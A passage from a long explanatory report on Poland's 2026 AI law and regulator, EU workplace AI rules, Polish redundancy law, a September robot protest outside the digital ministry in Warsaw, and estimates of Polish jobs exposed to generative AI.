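- On 27 July the official journal published the final text, Dziennik Ustaw's *Ustawa z dnia 3 lipca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026).
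- On 11 August most of the law took effect, as Digital Policy Alert's *Poland* records.

So the law had been in force for almost four weeks when the robots appeared. Kuliś may have been relying on old information, or Gazeta.pl or Notes from Poland may have misunderstood him. A vote three days before the march may also have caused the confusion. Łozińska (2026) reported in *Kto pokieruje komisją ds. sztucznej inteligencji* ("Who will head the AI commission?") that the Sejm had changed its rules of procedure on 4 September so that it could choose the new regulator's head. Someone who heard that the Sejm was working on AI that week might have assumed that the law was unfinished.

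The parts of Poland's AI law on inspections, enforcement proceedings and fines had a later start date than the rest. Rzeczpospolita's *Przed kontrolą KRiBSI. Jak uporządkować używanie AI w firmie* (2026) ("Before a KRiBSI inspection: how to put a company's use of AI in order") gives 28 October for the inspection rules. On the day of the march, the regulator had no head and could not yet inspect anyone.

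Kuliś's criticism that the text gave workers too little practical protection doesn't depend on whether it was a draft. The law's opening article lists supervision of the AI market, proceedings against those who break the rules, the accreditation of bodies that check AI systems, support for AI development, and fines, but not redundancy or retraining.

### Was Poland the first EU country to supervise AI?

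According to IntelliNews, which relied on Opolska360, Gawkowski claimed at the march that no other EU country had begun supervising the AI market before Poland. But even Ireland, which was also late, was slightly ahead of Poland. *President Connolly signs the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (President of Ireland, 2026) is dated 21 July, three days before the report of Nawrocki's signature.

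Other countries had acted much earlier. In May 2025, Denmark's parliament passed a law naming its AI authorities, and the law took effect that August. Italy followed with Law No. 132 of 23 September 2025. The AI Act required every member state to name its authorities by 2 August 2025, so Poland missed the deadline by almost a year.

The minister may have said something narrower than what Opolska360 and then IntelliNews reported. The Spanish government approved the statute of a dedicated AI supervision agency in August 2023, so the claim would still be wrong if he meant only that Poland was first to create a separate body just for AI, rather than giving the job to an existing office.

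### What the new regulator can do

The national authority created by the July law is the planned Commission for the Development and Security of Artificial Intelligence, though IntelliNews mentions them as if they were two bodies. The commission's Polish initials are KRiBSI, and calling it "the AI Commission" in English avoids confusion with the European Commission.

Gawkowski's announcement was less of a concession than it sounded, because the law already required parliament to appoint the head within two months of the law taking effect and the head to call the first meeting within three. The AI Commission has since met, according to KRiBSI's website, which lists the same address as the ministry's, ul. Królewska 27.

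The law in Dziennik Ustaw gives the AI Commission seven members. The Sejm appoints the head for five years with the upper house's consent, and the head chooses two deputies from candidates selected in an open competition. The other four come from the authorities for competition and consumers, financial supervision, broadcasting and telecommunications. None comes from the National Labour Inspectorate, which enforces employment law. Parliament designed the commission long before the protest about jobs, though the omission is strange if the commission was part of an answer to that protest.

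An inspection usually takes place remotely, with at least seven days' notice. Inspectors can demand documents, emails and access to computer systems, including data the company stores in another firm's cloud. If inspectors reasonably suspect harm to someone's life, health, safety or fundamental rights, the AI Commission can send them to the premises without the seven days' notice. A company that has broken the rules normally gets at least 30 days to comply. If it doesn't, the AI Commission can open formal proceedings, which may last up to six months and end in a fine.

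The AI Commission's strongest power is to order a company to stop using a system that directly threatens life, health, safety or fundamental rights. The order takes effect immediately and follows proceedings of no more than seven days. This emergency power fits Gawkowski's worry about uncontrolled humanoids well, because the commission could order a company to switch off a warehouse robot that was knocking people over.

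The same power would be much harder to use for an accounts clerk whose work a program now does. A lawyer might cite the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects workers against unjustified dismissal. That argument would probably fail, because the employer, not the program, dismisses the clerk, and labour courts already decide whether a dismissal was justified.

The law lets any person or organisation complain to the AI Commission, on paper if they can't do so electronically, so a trade union could complain about monitoring software on behalf of its members. The larger union federations and the Chief Labour Inspector can also nominate candidates for an advisory council of 9 to 15 people. The AI Commission chooses the members from these and other nominees and may ignore the council's opinions. However, it has to open proceedings when the council asks, which could make the council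 more useful to unions than its advisory status suggests.

Companies with duties under the AI Act get a stronger right than workers do. For 150 złoty (about €35), they can ask the AI Commission whether something they do or plan to do is lawful. If the Commission doesn't answer within 30 days, or 60 in complicated cases, the company's own interpretation becomes the official one for that case. A worker who wonders whether an employer's rating system is lawful can only file a complaint and wait for a decision.

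The head must also report to the Sejm every year on the risks AI creates in Poland and on the groups most exposed to them. Those groups could include office workers at risk of losing their jobs.

### What the sandboxes are for

The sandboxes were not a response to the protest either. EU law requires every member state to have at least one running by 2 August 2027, according to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

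Deputy minister Dariusz Standerski told Rzeczpospolita that setting up a sandbox would take about three months. Companies will compete for a limited number of places by submitting a technical description of their system, information about the product and the planned scale of its use. The AI Commission will score the applications, and small and medium-sized companies will take part free of charge. Skrzypecka expected sandboxes to help with public-sector systems but doubted they would do much for ordinary business products. She had never come across a project that succeeded because of a sandbox, and thought real customers would test a product better.

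The preliminary criteria that Rzeczpospolita lists do not include a system's effect on employment. A sandbox could even speed up the replacement of office workers, because it helps companies bring lawful products to market sooner. That may be good for the economy, but it is an odd response to people who asked for more time.

### What the AI Act requires at work

The AI Act treats some workplace uses of AI as high-risk, which means they are lawful but carry extra duties. These uses include filtering job applications, ranking candidates, deciding on promotion or dismissal, assigning tasks based on someone's behaviour or personality, and monitoring and rating performance.

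The company that develops such a system must manage its risks, check the quality of the data and document how it works. An employer who uses it must assign a competent person to oversee it. The employer must also tell the affected workers and their representatives before using it, but the AI Act doesn't require their agreement.

A few uses of AI are unlawful. An employer may not use it to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre therefore can't use software to detect which operators sound irritated. The maximum fine for breaking this ban is €35 million or, for a large company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

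Most of the high-risk duties are not yet in force because the EU postponed them, delaying the rules most relevant to employees by almost a year and a half. The European Commission proposed the change in 2025, and the amending law, known as the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case. Poland's official journal published the law creating the country's AI regulator, the AI Commission, on the same day.

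| Rule | Effect at work | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions | Employers may not use such systems, apart from medical and safety uses | 2 February 2025 |
| AI skills | Employers must support the AI skills of staff who use AI | 2 February 2025; weaker since 27 July 2026 |
| Transparency | Customers must be able to tell that they are dealing with a chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in employment | Human oversight and notice to workers | 2 December 2027, previously 2 August 2026 |
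| High-risk AI built into regulated products | Safety duties, mainly for manufacturers | 2 August 2028 |

National Law Review and *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, both confirm that the December 2027 date covers employment. Cuatrecasas adds that systems on the market before the deadline can get a grace period. An employer could therefore keep using an older ranking program outside the new rules until its developer significantly changes the design.

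*Akt zbiorczy prawa cyfrowego dotyczący AI* (Parlament Europejski i Rada, 2026), the Polish text of the amendment, explains the delay by saying that technical standards and national authorities were both late, which made it harder than expected for companies to comply. Poland was one of the countries that caused this problem.

The same amendment weakened the AI Act's only general duty on training. Employers previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it. They now have to take measures to help those staff learn about it, because legislators considered the stricter duty too burdensome, especially for smaller firms. Neither version would have helped people who lose their jobs to AI, since the duty covers only those who operate or use AI for the company.

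The ban on systems that assess emotions at work could have the earliest practical effect in Polish workplaces. Pamela Krzypkowska, then the candidate to head the AI Commission, told a Senate hearing on 15 September that she wanted the first inspections to include these systems. Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026) ("First AI inspections already planned") reports that her list also included apps that create fake nude images. Such inspections would protect employees from intrusive employers but not from redundancy.

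None of these rules stops an employer from replacing staff. From December 2027, the AI Act will classify software as high-risk if a company uses it to choose which of its clerks to dismiss. But the Act adds no protection for clerks when a manager dismisses all of them after the company buys AI that does their work.

### A firm of 200 replaces 25 office staff

The Polish law that applies to job displacement is much older than the current wave of AI. It consists mainly of the Act of 13 March 2003 on dismissals for reasons unrelated to the employee, which covers employers with at least 20 employees.

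Suppose a company with 200 employees buys an AI system that processes invoices and answers customers' letters. It decides to dismiss 25 office workers, all with permanent employment contracts, within one month. It would have to go through these steps:

1. The company buys and installs the system. It needs no permit and doesn't have to tell the AI Commission. It must support the AI skills of the staff who will use the new system, but not of the 25 who will leave.
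2. If the staff have elected a works council, management must inform it about expected changes in employment and consult it on them. This duty comes from an Act of 7 April 2006 and covers employers with at least 50 employees. The council can object, but it can't veto the plan.
3. Management counts the dismissals. In a company with 100 to 299 employees, the special procedure for collective redundancies starts when the employer dismisses 10% of the workforce within 30 days. Here that means 20 people, so the company has to follow it.
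4. Management writes to the trade unions with its reasons, the jobs affected, the timetable and the criteria for choosing people. The two sides have up to 20 days to reach an agreement. They must discuss how to avoid or reduce the dismissals, including through retraining, but the company doesn't have to provide any. If they fail to agree, management sets the terms itself. In a company without unions, it consults representatives whom the staff have chosen.
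5. The company informs the county labour office at the start of the consultation and again at the end. No contract in the group may end until 30 days after the second notification.
6. Managers choose the people and give them notice, which is three months for anyone with at least three years' service. EU data protection law generally bars them from leaving the choice entirely to software. Some employees, such as pregnant women and people close to retirement, have extra protection.
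7. The company pays severance of one month's wages to people with less than two years' service, two months' wages for two to eight years, and three months' wages for more than eight. The law caps each payment at 15 times the minimum monthly wage, or 72,090 złoty in 2026.
8. If the company hires again for the same kind of work within 15 months, it must take back former employees who told it within a year that they wanted to return.

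This procedure gives people some time and money. A clerk with long service would leave roughly four months after the consultation began. But it is unlikely to change the company's decision. If each of the 25 earns 8,000 złoty a month, and five have worked there for less than two years, ten for two to eight years, and ten for longer, the severance comes to 55 months' wages, or 440,000 złoty. The company will save 200,000 złoty in wages every month, so it recovers the severance in just over two months, leaving aside the price of the AI system.

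The right to return helps even less when software replaces workers. It was designed for companies that cut staff in a bad year and hire again when orders pick up. A company that now processes its invoices with a program has no reason to hire invoice clerks again unless the program works poorly.

The clerks can appeal to a labour court within 21 days. The court will check whether their jobs really disappeared and whether the company used fair criteria to choose them for dismissal. It will not judge whether replacing them with AI was a good idea, because Polish courts let employers decide how to organise their businesses.

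The company could also avoid much of the procedure, including the collective consultation, by spreading out the dismissals. If it dismissed 15 people in one month and the other 10 well over a month later, it would never reach 20 within 30 days, though it would still owe severance. People on civil-law contracts and self-employed contractors, both common in Poland, don't count towards the threshold and have no right to this severance. The Act also excludes temporary workers employed by an agency. Kuliś's own agency, Weegree, supplies such workers, and a company that wants to replace people cheaply would probably start with them.

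Polish law contains a duty that comes closer to Democratism's call for help with retraining. An employer that plans to dismiss at least 50 people within three months must agree with the county labour office on what help those workers will receive, which can include training and job placement. The company in this example dismissed only 25, so the duty does not apply. Its former clerks can register as unemployed and apply for publicly funded training, but they have to arrange this themselves. Before dismissing them, the company could have applied for public money through the National Training Fund to retrain them, but employers are not required to apply.

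Kuliś was therefore broadly right that workers have little practical protection against automation, but he wrongly blamed the AI law, which mostly sets up a regulator. The gap is in redundancy and retraining law, which is the responsibility of the labour ministry rather than the ministry where the robots stood.

### What could give workers more protection

The EU's AI Act expressly allows Poland and other member states to adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers. Unions, politicians and researchers have proposed several such rules.

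A proposed amendment to Poland's Trade Unions Act, first put to the Sejm during its previous term, would require employers to explain to unions the rules behind any algorithm that affects pay, working conditions or whether people keep their jobs. An EU directive already gives similar rights to people who work through platforms such as Uber, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked for comparable rules for all workers. *Europejska Komisja Zatrudnienia i Spraw Socjalnych*, a sponsored article on the regional news site 24Kurier, reports that the Parliament's employment committee has continued to press the issue, arguing that some companies use AI in breach of labour standards.

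Information would help workers whom software monitors or rates, since they can't challenge a score without knowing how the employer arrived at it. The main objection is that information does little for workers whom software replaces. The union in the example could learn exactly how the invoice program works and still be unable to save the 25 jobs. Employers would also object that they often rent such systems and don't know the details themselves.

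Another approach is to negotiate before the technology arrives, through collective agreements and joint training, both of which are on SGH's list of options. In the company of 200, an agreement might rule out dismissals for a year after the system is introduced and give the clerks first claim on other vacancies. Some clerks would retire or leave during that year anyway, so fewer would need to be dismissed afterwards.

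The difficulty is deciding when AI has been "introduced". Klaudia Rybak notes in Rzeczpospolita that AI features can arrive in an update to software a company has used for years. Management may not notice the change, let alone open negotiations. An agreement could avoid this problem by making planned job losses the trigger for negotiations instead of the technology, but by then the company has usually bought the system. Most private companies in Poland also have no collective agreement to build on.

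The third possibility, which follows from Campa's argument about the right to work, is to protect people's incomes instead of their jobs. Poland could start by lowering the threshold of 50 dismissals, so that the 25 clerks would also get an agreed programme of help, and by paying them close to their old wage while they retrain. These measures would answer Democratism's questions more directly than anything Gawkowski announced.

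A government would do better to help everyone who is made redundant than only those who lost their jobs to AI. It might prefer the narrower scheme to limit the cost, but the wider one would be far easier to run. Employers rarely have a single reason for cutting staff, and under the narrower scheme the 25 clerks would have to prove that they lost their work to a program rather than to a fall in orders or a move to cheaper offices abroad. They would also need the same help whatever the cause.

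## What the robots could do without people

Kuliś told AFP that the robots could "already move around freely", and he gave this as a reason to act quickly. The phrase could mean that a humanoid can stay upright by itself, find its own way along a street, work out what to tell a reporter, or do a paid job for a whole shift unsupervised. Walking robots on sale in 2026 routinely stay upright by themselves, but it is much less clear that the ones in Warsaw did anything else without help.

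### Who made them

The only model that reporters identified, the A3, is made by Agibot, whose product page, *A3*, presents the robot as the company's own. Opolska360's claim that Delta Robots built the machines, which Hajdari repeated, is therefore wrong for that model. Agibot is based in Shanghai and was only three years old in July 2026, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). The A3 was expected to go on sale in late April, less than five months before the march, according to CnTechPost's *Agibot reveals technical details of new humanoid robot ahead of official launch* (2026).

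The make of the other robots is less certain. Delta Robots already had walking humanoids and robot dogs from Unitree in 2025, and it probably brought some of them. Garry, the humanoid that Super Express photographed, could be a Unitree, another Agibot or something else. Delta Robots probably had no humanoid of its own design, since it would have had good reason to show one to the international press, and the robot that gave the interview was an Agibot. Kuliś also spoke of humanoids arriving in containers from China, which would be an odd remark from a Polish manufacturer of humanoids.

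The city of Opole was therefore right to call the company an importer that programs its robots. Opolska360 may have confused programming a robot with building it.

What the robots could do without people also depends on which A3 was there. AFP wrote only "Agibot A3", but in July Agibot (2026) announced a second version, the A3 Ultra, which can do far more by itself. The table compares both versions with Unitree's smaller G1. The A3 figures come from two datasheets published by the robotics marketplace RBTX, *AGIBOT A3* and *AGIBOT A3 Ultra*, and the G1 figures come from the Polish retailer Botland's page *Humanoid robot*. Two of the three robots carry lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses.

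| | Agibot A3 | Agibot A3 Ultra | Unitree G1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height and weight | 173 cm, 55 kg | 173 cm, 56 kg | 132 cm, about 35 kg |
| Sensors for its surroundings | Two colour cameras | Lidar, depth cameras, surround-view cameras | Lidar, one depth camera |
| Finding its own way | Not listed | Listed as a main function | Possible with its sensors |
| Load per arm | 5 kg | 5 kg | About 2 kg |

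The model was more likely the plain A3, because the Ultra was only seven weeks old. Agibot markets the plain model as "born for the stage" and suggests using it as a dancer, a martial artist or a theme park guide. Agibot warns in its online store that the abilities shown in its platform demonstrations are not switched on by default and may need further programming.

### How a humanoid walks

A two-legged robot falls over unless something keeps correcting its joints. Engineers usually train the software that does this, the balance controller, in a simulation. Thousands of virtual copies of the robot try to walk, and a program scores each attempt, with points for moving at the requested speed and penalties for falling. The copies collapse almost immediately at first, but the program adjusts the controller towards whatever scored well and repeats the process many times, a method called reinforcement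 learning. Engineers also vary the grip of the virtual floor and give the copies random shoves, because real conditions never quite match the simulation. Then they load the finished controller onto the real robot.

On the street, the controller reads the angle of each joint and the tilt of the body, compares the movement with the intended one, and sends each motor a correction. This loop runs dozens of times a second, according to a reseller's page, American Satellite's *Agibot A3 Dual-Battery Interactive Service Humanoid Robot*. The page doesn't make clear how Agibot trained the A3's controller, but Agibot used reinforcement learning to train the controller for one of its quadrupeds, according to Europa Satellite's *AgiBot D1 MaxPro Quadruped Robot Dog*. That controller changes the robot dog's posture and the timing of its steps on gravel, slippery ground or stairs.

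The A3 has 31 powered joints, more than anyone could correct by hand, so any robot that walked in Warsaw was in that sense walking by itself.

But a balance controller doesn't choose a destination. It needs an order, such as "forward at half a metre per second, turning slightly left", and it works the same way wherever the order comes from. There are several possibilities:

- A person can steer. The A3's datasheet lists a handheld remote control, and the distributor RobotShop offers teleoperation systems, which let someone control a robot from a distance, as accessories for Agibot's machines.
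- The robot can follow a script. Agibot's software lets someone record a movement and play it back, and a separate program sets the movements, speech and formation of more than 100 robots at once. Each A3 works out its position to within 10 cm from short radio pulses. This tells it where it is, but not whether a child has run in front of it.
- The robot can navigate. Software builds a map from the lidar and cameras, plans a path around obstacles and gives the orders itself. One rental firm's page, Robotics Center's *Event Robot Rental*, advertises groups of 10 to 15 robot dogs that roam an event on their own for eight or nine hours, with staff swapping the batteries.

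Only navigation comes close to what most people would understand by moving around freely.

### Who was steering in Warsaw

The main reports do not explain how Delta Robots controlled its machines that day. AFP described them marching in circles. *Πρωτοφανής διαδήλωση στη Πολωνία* ("Unprecedented demonstration in Poland"; Κολυβά, 2026), the Greek HuffPost's version of the same dispatch, describes them going back and forth on a pedestrian street. An operator could produce either movement with a script or a remote control, so neither description is evidence that the robots navigated on their own.

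The organisers probably controlled the robots in more than one way. Agibot advertises its formation software for its own robots, and making it direct a Unitree dog would take extra work. With two makes and two body shapes, it would have been simpler to let some robots stand still, run a routine on others and steer the rest.

The best Polish comparison is Edward Warchocki, the Unitree humanoid that became famous for chasing boars. ThePrint, citing the broadcaster TVP World, reports that it can walk autonomously but that its owners control it manually in public. A weaker source, the Robots In Life blog post *A Robot Walked Into Poland's Parliament. Nobody Asked What It Was Recording*, describes the same arrangement, in which a joystick controls its walking and AI handles conversation. This makes sense, because a humanoid that walks into someone could seriously injure them, while a silly remark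 is unlikely to do harm.

Event companies have the same reason to be careful. Robotics Center promises a dedicated operator for the whole show when it supplies humanoids and quadrupeds together. Delta Robots may well have done something similar, since Malinowski wrote that the machines protested under people's watchful eyes. He doesn't make clear whether those people were steering the robots or only watching them.

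Kuliś's claim is true if "freely" means without a cable or frame to hold the robots up, but unproven if it means that they chose where to go. Delta Robots could have settled this quickly by having its staff put down any remote controls and letting one humanoid find its own way through the photographers to the ministry's door.

Gawkowski was alarmed by uncontrolled AI models inside humanoids. That concern applies much better to a machine like the A3 Ultra than to a robot that follows a joystick or a recorded routine, which has no such model deciding where it walks. Data might have been a more immediate concern for a digital affairs minister. According to Robots In Life, security researchers have documented that Unitree's G1 sends data to servers in China every five minutes, without any action by an operator. It is not known whether any of the robots outside the ministry were G1s.

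### The robot that spoke to AFP

The slogans played through separate loudspeakers, possibly because the A3's own two 5-watt speakers are loud enough for a conversation at arm's length but not for a crowd in the street.

The A3 did speak in an interview, telling AFP that the robots present "are meant to show that this technology is already a reality". AFP did not explain how the robot produced this answer. It called the A3 "AI-powered", which could refer to how the robot balances or how it converses.

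When a robot like this holds a real conversation, it normally works as follows:

1. Microphones pick up the question. The A3 has eight, which help to separate one voice from the noise around it.
2. Speech recognition turns the sound into text.
3. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, writes a reply. It follows a prompt, which is a set of instructions from the owner about who the robot is supposed to be, where it is and what it should talk about.
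4. Speech synthesis reads the reply aloud.

The A3 can hold a conversation without a wake word, the phrase that activates many voice assistants, according to *AGIBOT A3* in the robot directory Humanoid.guide. Agibot also sells a tool for designing the robot's character.

However, there are simpler ways to produce the same sentence. The company could have stored an answer for the robot to play when someone asked why it was there, or a person could have supplied the words live. The artist Chris Csíkszentmihályi has been making robots that work in this second way since 2015. His *Cover's comment* describes Probots, which stand in for human protesters and fold into a suitcase. An operator, possibly in another country, steers each one from a smartphone, and its megaphone can produce artificial speech or relay the operator's voice. A reporter in front of the A3 could not easily have told these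 methods apart.

Whichever method Delta Robots used, the content of the answer almost certainly came from people. A language model has no information about why 30 robots are standing outside a Polish ministry unless someone supplies it in the prompt or the question. The answer also closely matches the organisers' message. Kuliś had explained the robots' purpose to AFP in much the same way, and Democratism wrote in a Facebook post quoted by IntelliNews that "the future is already here".

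The sentence is therefore good evidence of what the organisers wanted reporters to hear. It doesn't show that the robot holds a view about AI, because the owner could have changed the view by changing the text. With a different prompt, the same A3 could have told AFP that fears about jobs were exaggerated. Much of a robot's personality may also be a setting. In a radio interview that ThePrint describes, Warchocki spoke English but kept using *kurde*, a Polish word roughly equivalent to "damn", which doesn't mean that it was annoyed.

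A human witness also has something at stake. A warehouse worker who says that robots frighten her can describe her job and what she would lose, and a reporter can check some of it. The A3 had no job to lose and no reason of its own to be there. Csíkszentmihályi raises this problem about his own machines when he asks what it means to put "a vacant body in public space" that neither understands a protest nor benefits from it. Human spokespeople also read out lines that others have written, but they can refuse, resign or later admit that they disagreed, which is why people give some weight to what they say.

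Some later versions of the story handled the quotation better than others. The Hungarian site PCGURU wrote in *Emberek helyett ROBOTOK tüntettek Varsóban az AI szigorúbb szabályozásáért* (2026) ("Robots instead of people demonstrated in Warsaw for stricter AI regulation") that the A3 spoke on the organisers' behalf, which is the fairest description. *In Poland, robots protest against AI*, from the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, wrongly attributed the remark about moving freely to the robot instead of Kuliś, whose company supplied it. Its readers would have thought that the robot had vouched for its own independence.

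AFP's journalist could have told readers much more by asking the A3 for the best argument against regulation, or by asking it the same question twice to see if the wording changed. Asking Kuliś to show the prompt would have been even better.

### What humanoids were doing for pay in 2026

Manufacturers' figures support Kuliś's case for urgency better than the robots in Warsaw did. Agibot (2026) said in January that it had shipped 5,000 robots. According to CnTechPost, the 10,000th left the production line in March, and the Shanghai government put production at 15,000 humanoids in June. The January figure counts deliveries and the later ones count robots built, so they aren't strictly comparable, but production was clearly growing fast.

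Agibot's 15,000 robots were still few compared with the number of workers. Kuliś said that almost a million Polish jobs were directly at risk. If Agibot sent all 15,000 to Poland and each replaced one person, they would take about 1.5% of those jobs. The company built about 5,000 robots between March and June, and at that pace it would need 50 years to make a million. Output is rising and Agibot has competitors, so reaching a million would take much less time, but factory output would still limit how fast robots could replace workers.

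Many of these machines also do work that hardly anyone did before. In July, more than 30 Agibot robots, about as many as Kuliś brought to the ministry, gave directions, information and demonstrations at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Four days before the march, a robot danced on the company's stand at an electronics fair in Berlin. Some of this work competes with human guides and performers, but much of it is advertising for robots.

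Factory work is a better test of what robots can do without people. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (2025) describes a three-hour livestream in which a team of Agibot A2-W robots, a different model from the A3, carried boxes between assembly stations. According to the article, the team completed two full shifts during the broadcast and moved over 800 boxes in each. Two ordinary factory shifts would take much longer than three hours, so it is unclear how fast the robots worked. They moved about nine boxes a minute if each shift lasted 90 minutes, but fewer than two a minute if each lasted eight hours.

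Even the higher figure wouldn't show whether the robots were faster than people. That comparison would also require knowing how many robots were on the team, how heavy the boxes were, how often staff had to step in, and how quickly human workers had done the same job. A good test would run for months, because a robot that works well for three hours on camera may still stop twice a day.

Ideally, someone other than the manufacturer would supply such figures. eWeek's *China's New Humanoid Robot Isn't Showing Off* notes that many of the claims about endurance and deployment come from Agibot itself, and that wider adoption will probably depend on whether customers can match these results in everyday production. Agibot's senior vice-president Yao Maoqing told Shanghai media that 2026 would be the year the industry moved from trials to large-scale commercial use. In January, the company had said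 that most of the industry was still at the prototype or pilot stage. Agibot was trying to look better than its rivals, but its statement supports a fairly cautious view of humanoid work in general.

Price is no longer the main obstacle. Humanoid.guide lists the A3 at $45,000, and Agibot says it is designed to last up to three years. Excluding repairs and an operator, that comes to at least $15,000 a year, very roughly what a Polish worker on the minimum wage earns. Robot dogs are cheaper. The Polish electronics shop x-kom sells the *Unitree Go2-W Standard Version* for 49,900 złoty (about €11,600) and also rents out robots.

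The A3 is held back by its hands, not its legs or batteries. Its datasheet gives a walking speed of 1.8 metres per second, faster than most pedestrians, and a battery life of up to 10 hours. But the standard model comes with demonstration hands, and Humanoid.guide scores it 0 for manipulation, meaning the handling of objects, and 5 for navigation. The manipulation score is plausible, though the navigation score looks generous because the datasheet mentions no navigation system. People who stack shelves, pack parcels or change hospital beds spend the day handling objects, so even a robot that can do a somersault is no threat to their jobs if it can't do the same.

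Agibot seems to agree, since it makes other robots for such work. It designed the A3, the robot that spoke for threatened workers in Warsaw, for show business. It launched the A3 in April with four other new machines, including robots for retail, industry and field inspection.

### Walking robots and office work

The parade was decent evidence that humanoids had become easy to obtain. A decade earlier, the same business had licensed Pepper, which moves on wheels. By September 2026 it could bring about 30 walking robots to a government building, including a model that had gone on sale only a few months earlier. Kuliś is right that this happened quickly, and a ministry that writes rules for machines in public places has good reason to notice the change.

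The march was weak evidence that robots were about to take over physical work. None of the robots' reported actions was a task that an employer would pay a warehouse worker or a cleaner to do. People who saw the robots could reasonably conclude that better ones were coming, but they would have learned more about the danger to jobs from a video of one machine unloading a lorry all day.

The parade provided no evidence for the other half of Kuliś's warning, which was about knowledge work, where the threat comes from software. Banning humanoid robots from every workplace in Poland would leave office workers just as exposed to that threat.

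The interview was the part of the display closest to office work. If a language model wrote the A3's answer, it did a small part of a press officer's job, and it would have done it equally well on a laptop. The organisers could have set up a laptop running a language model outside the ministry and let officials give it a day's worth of letters to answer. That would have tested Kuliś's warning about office jobs much better than 30 robots with flags did, though it might have drawn less press coverage.

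## How many Polish jobs are exposed to AI

Super Express reported Kuliś as saying that AI indirectly threatens 30% of occupations and directly threatens 5%, or nearly a million jobs. It named no source for these figures, and it paraphrased him, so some of the wording may be the reporter's.

The figures almost certainly come from research that the Ministry of Digital Affairs paid for. Troszyński, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Generatywna sztuczna inteligencja a polski rynek pracy* ("Generative AI and the Polish labour market"), estimated that 30.3% of jobs in Poland, about 5.08 million, were exposed to generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or computer code. They put 4.9% of jobs, or 817,500, in the most exposed category. NASK, a Polish state research institute, ran the project with the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. In a supplement,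 Troszyński and colleagues thank Dariusz Standerski, the deputy minister, and Pamela Krzypkowska, later the candidate to head the AI Commission. The ministry therefore knew these numbers more than a year before the march.

### Exposed or threatened?

Super Express rounded the percentages fairly but reported shares of workers as shares of occupations. In the study, 30.3% of workers are in exposed occupations and 4.9% are in the top category. Of the 2,539 occupations in the official Polish classification that the researchers could score, 24.9% are exposed and only 27, or 1.1%, are in the top category. "Nearly a million" is also somewhat high, because 5% of the 16.72 million workers in the study is 836,000.

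The change from "exposed" to "threatened" matters more. The study has no categories of direct and indirect threat. Its 4.9% is the most exposed part of the 30.3%, and the researchers warn that exposure does not mean an occupation will inevitably disappear. NASK also says on its website that the purpose of the index "is not to predict the disappearance of jobs".

Polskie Radio's headline *Up to 5 million Polish jobs at risk from generative AI* (2025) blurred the same distinction before Kuliś did, although the article itself described partial automation. The study's Polish term, *podatność*, is closer in meaning to "susceptibility" than "exposure", which makes the mistake easier to make.

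The figures, including the reported 5% of jobs directly threatened by AI, also cover only generative AI, not robots like the 30 humanoids and robot dogs outside the ministry. The study found no exposure among 2.3 million industrial workers and craftspeople or 1.25 million people in farming, forestry and fishing. About 597,000 of the 817,500 most exposed jobs belong to office clerks.

Women hold most of those jobs. The top exposure category includes 7.9% of working women and 2.3% of working men, because women do most of Poland's clerical work.

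### How the researchers measured exposure

Troszyński and colleagues did not ask whether AI could do a whole job. They scored the separate tasks that make up each job and then combined the scores:

1. They started from the Polish classification, which lists almost 30,000 tasks. An invoice clerk, for example, issues invoices, keeps a register of customers and archives copies of sales documents.
2. They asked 1,640 working people to rate 2,861 of the tasks from 0, meaning that generative AI could not automate the task, to 100, meaning that it could do so fully. At least 20 people rated each task.
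3. Polish and foreign experts checked 608 of these tasks and added their own scores.
4. An AI model used the human scores to predict scores for all the Polish tasks and for 3,266 tasks in the ILO's international classification. Experts then corrected the international scores that differed most from a 2023 version of the index.
5. The researchers averaged the scores for each occupation on a scale from 0 to 1. They also calculated the standard deviation, which is larger when an occupation mixes tasks that suit AI with tasks that don't.
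6. They sorted occupations into categories with fixed cut-offs. To count the people in each category, they used Poland's labour force survey for late 2023 and most of 2024.

| Category | Cut-off | Share of workers | Jobs | Share of occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high exposure | Average at least 0.6, and at least 0.5 after subtracting the standard deviation | 4.9% | 817,500 | 1.1% |
| High | Average from 0.5 to just under 0.6 | 8.6% | 1.4 million | 7.2% |
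| Moderate | Average from 0.4 to just under 0.5, and at least 0.5 after adding the standard deviation | 9.6% | 1.6 million | 13.4% |
| Low | Average under 0.4, but at least 0.5 after adding the standard deviation | 7.3% | 1.2 million | 3.2% |
| Minimal or none | All other occupations | 69.7% | 11.6 million | 75.2% |

The invoice clerk's seven tasks score between 0.65 and 0.75, with an average of 0.69 and a standard deviation of only about 0.03, so the occupation easily qualifies for the top category. A roofer's 15 tasks average about 0.14. AI might help a roofer plan a job, since reading the working drawings scores 0.35, but it won't lay the tiles, a task that scores 0.08.

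The 30% total includes jobs that AI would barely change. An occupation needs only a few tasks suited to AI to fall in the low category, and more than half of the 5.08 million exposed jobs are in the low and moderate categories. Service and sales workers are the largest group in the low category, at 881,000 people. A shop assistant, for example, might use a chatbot to write product labels but would still have to serve customers.

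The scores are given to two decimal places but are less precise than that. People rated fewer than one in ten of the Polish tasks, and the AI model scored the rest. Some results look odd. For example, an invoice clerk's duty to arrange the workstation according to safety and fire rules scores 0.65, although a chatbot can't do physical work, while a roofer's duty to organise the work site scores 0.25. That mistake does no harm here, since the clerk's average would be 0.69 without it, but similar mistakes could put an occupation near a cut-off in the wrong category.

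The researchers report a correlation of 0.92 between their results for the Polish and international classifications. This means the method is consistent, but it isn't evidence that the scores are right, because both sets use the same human ratings and the same model. The project's researchers write on eTrade for all, a website about digital trade, that many clerical tasks are harder to automate in practice than in theory.

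### Why another Polish estimate is lower

Korgul, Witczak and Święcicki (2024) counted 3.68 million people, about 22% of Polish workers, in the occupations most exposed to AI. They wrote *AI na polskim rynku pracy* ("AI on the Polish labour market") for the Polish Economic Institute, a state think tank.

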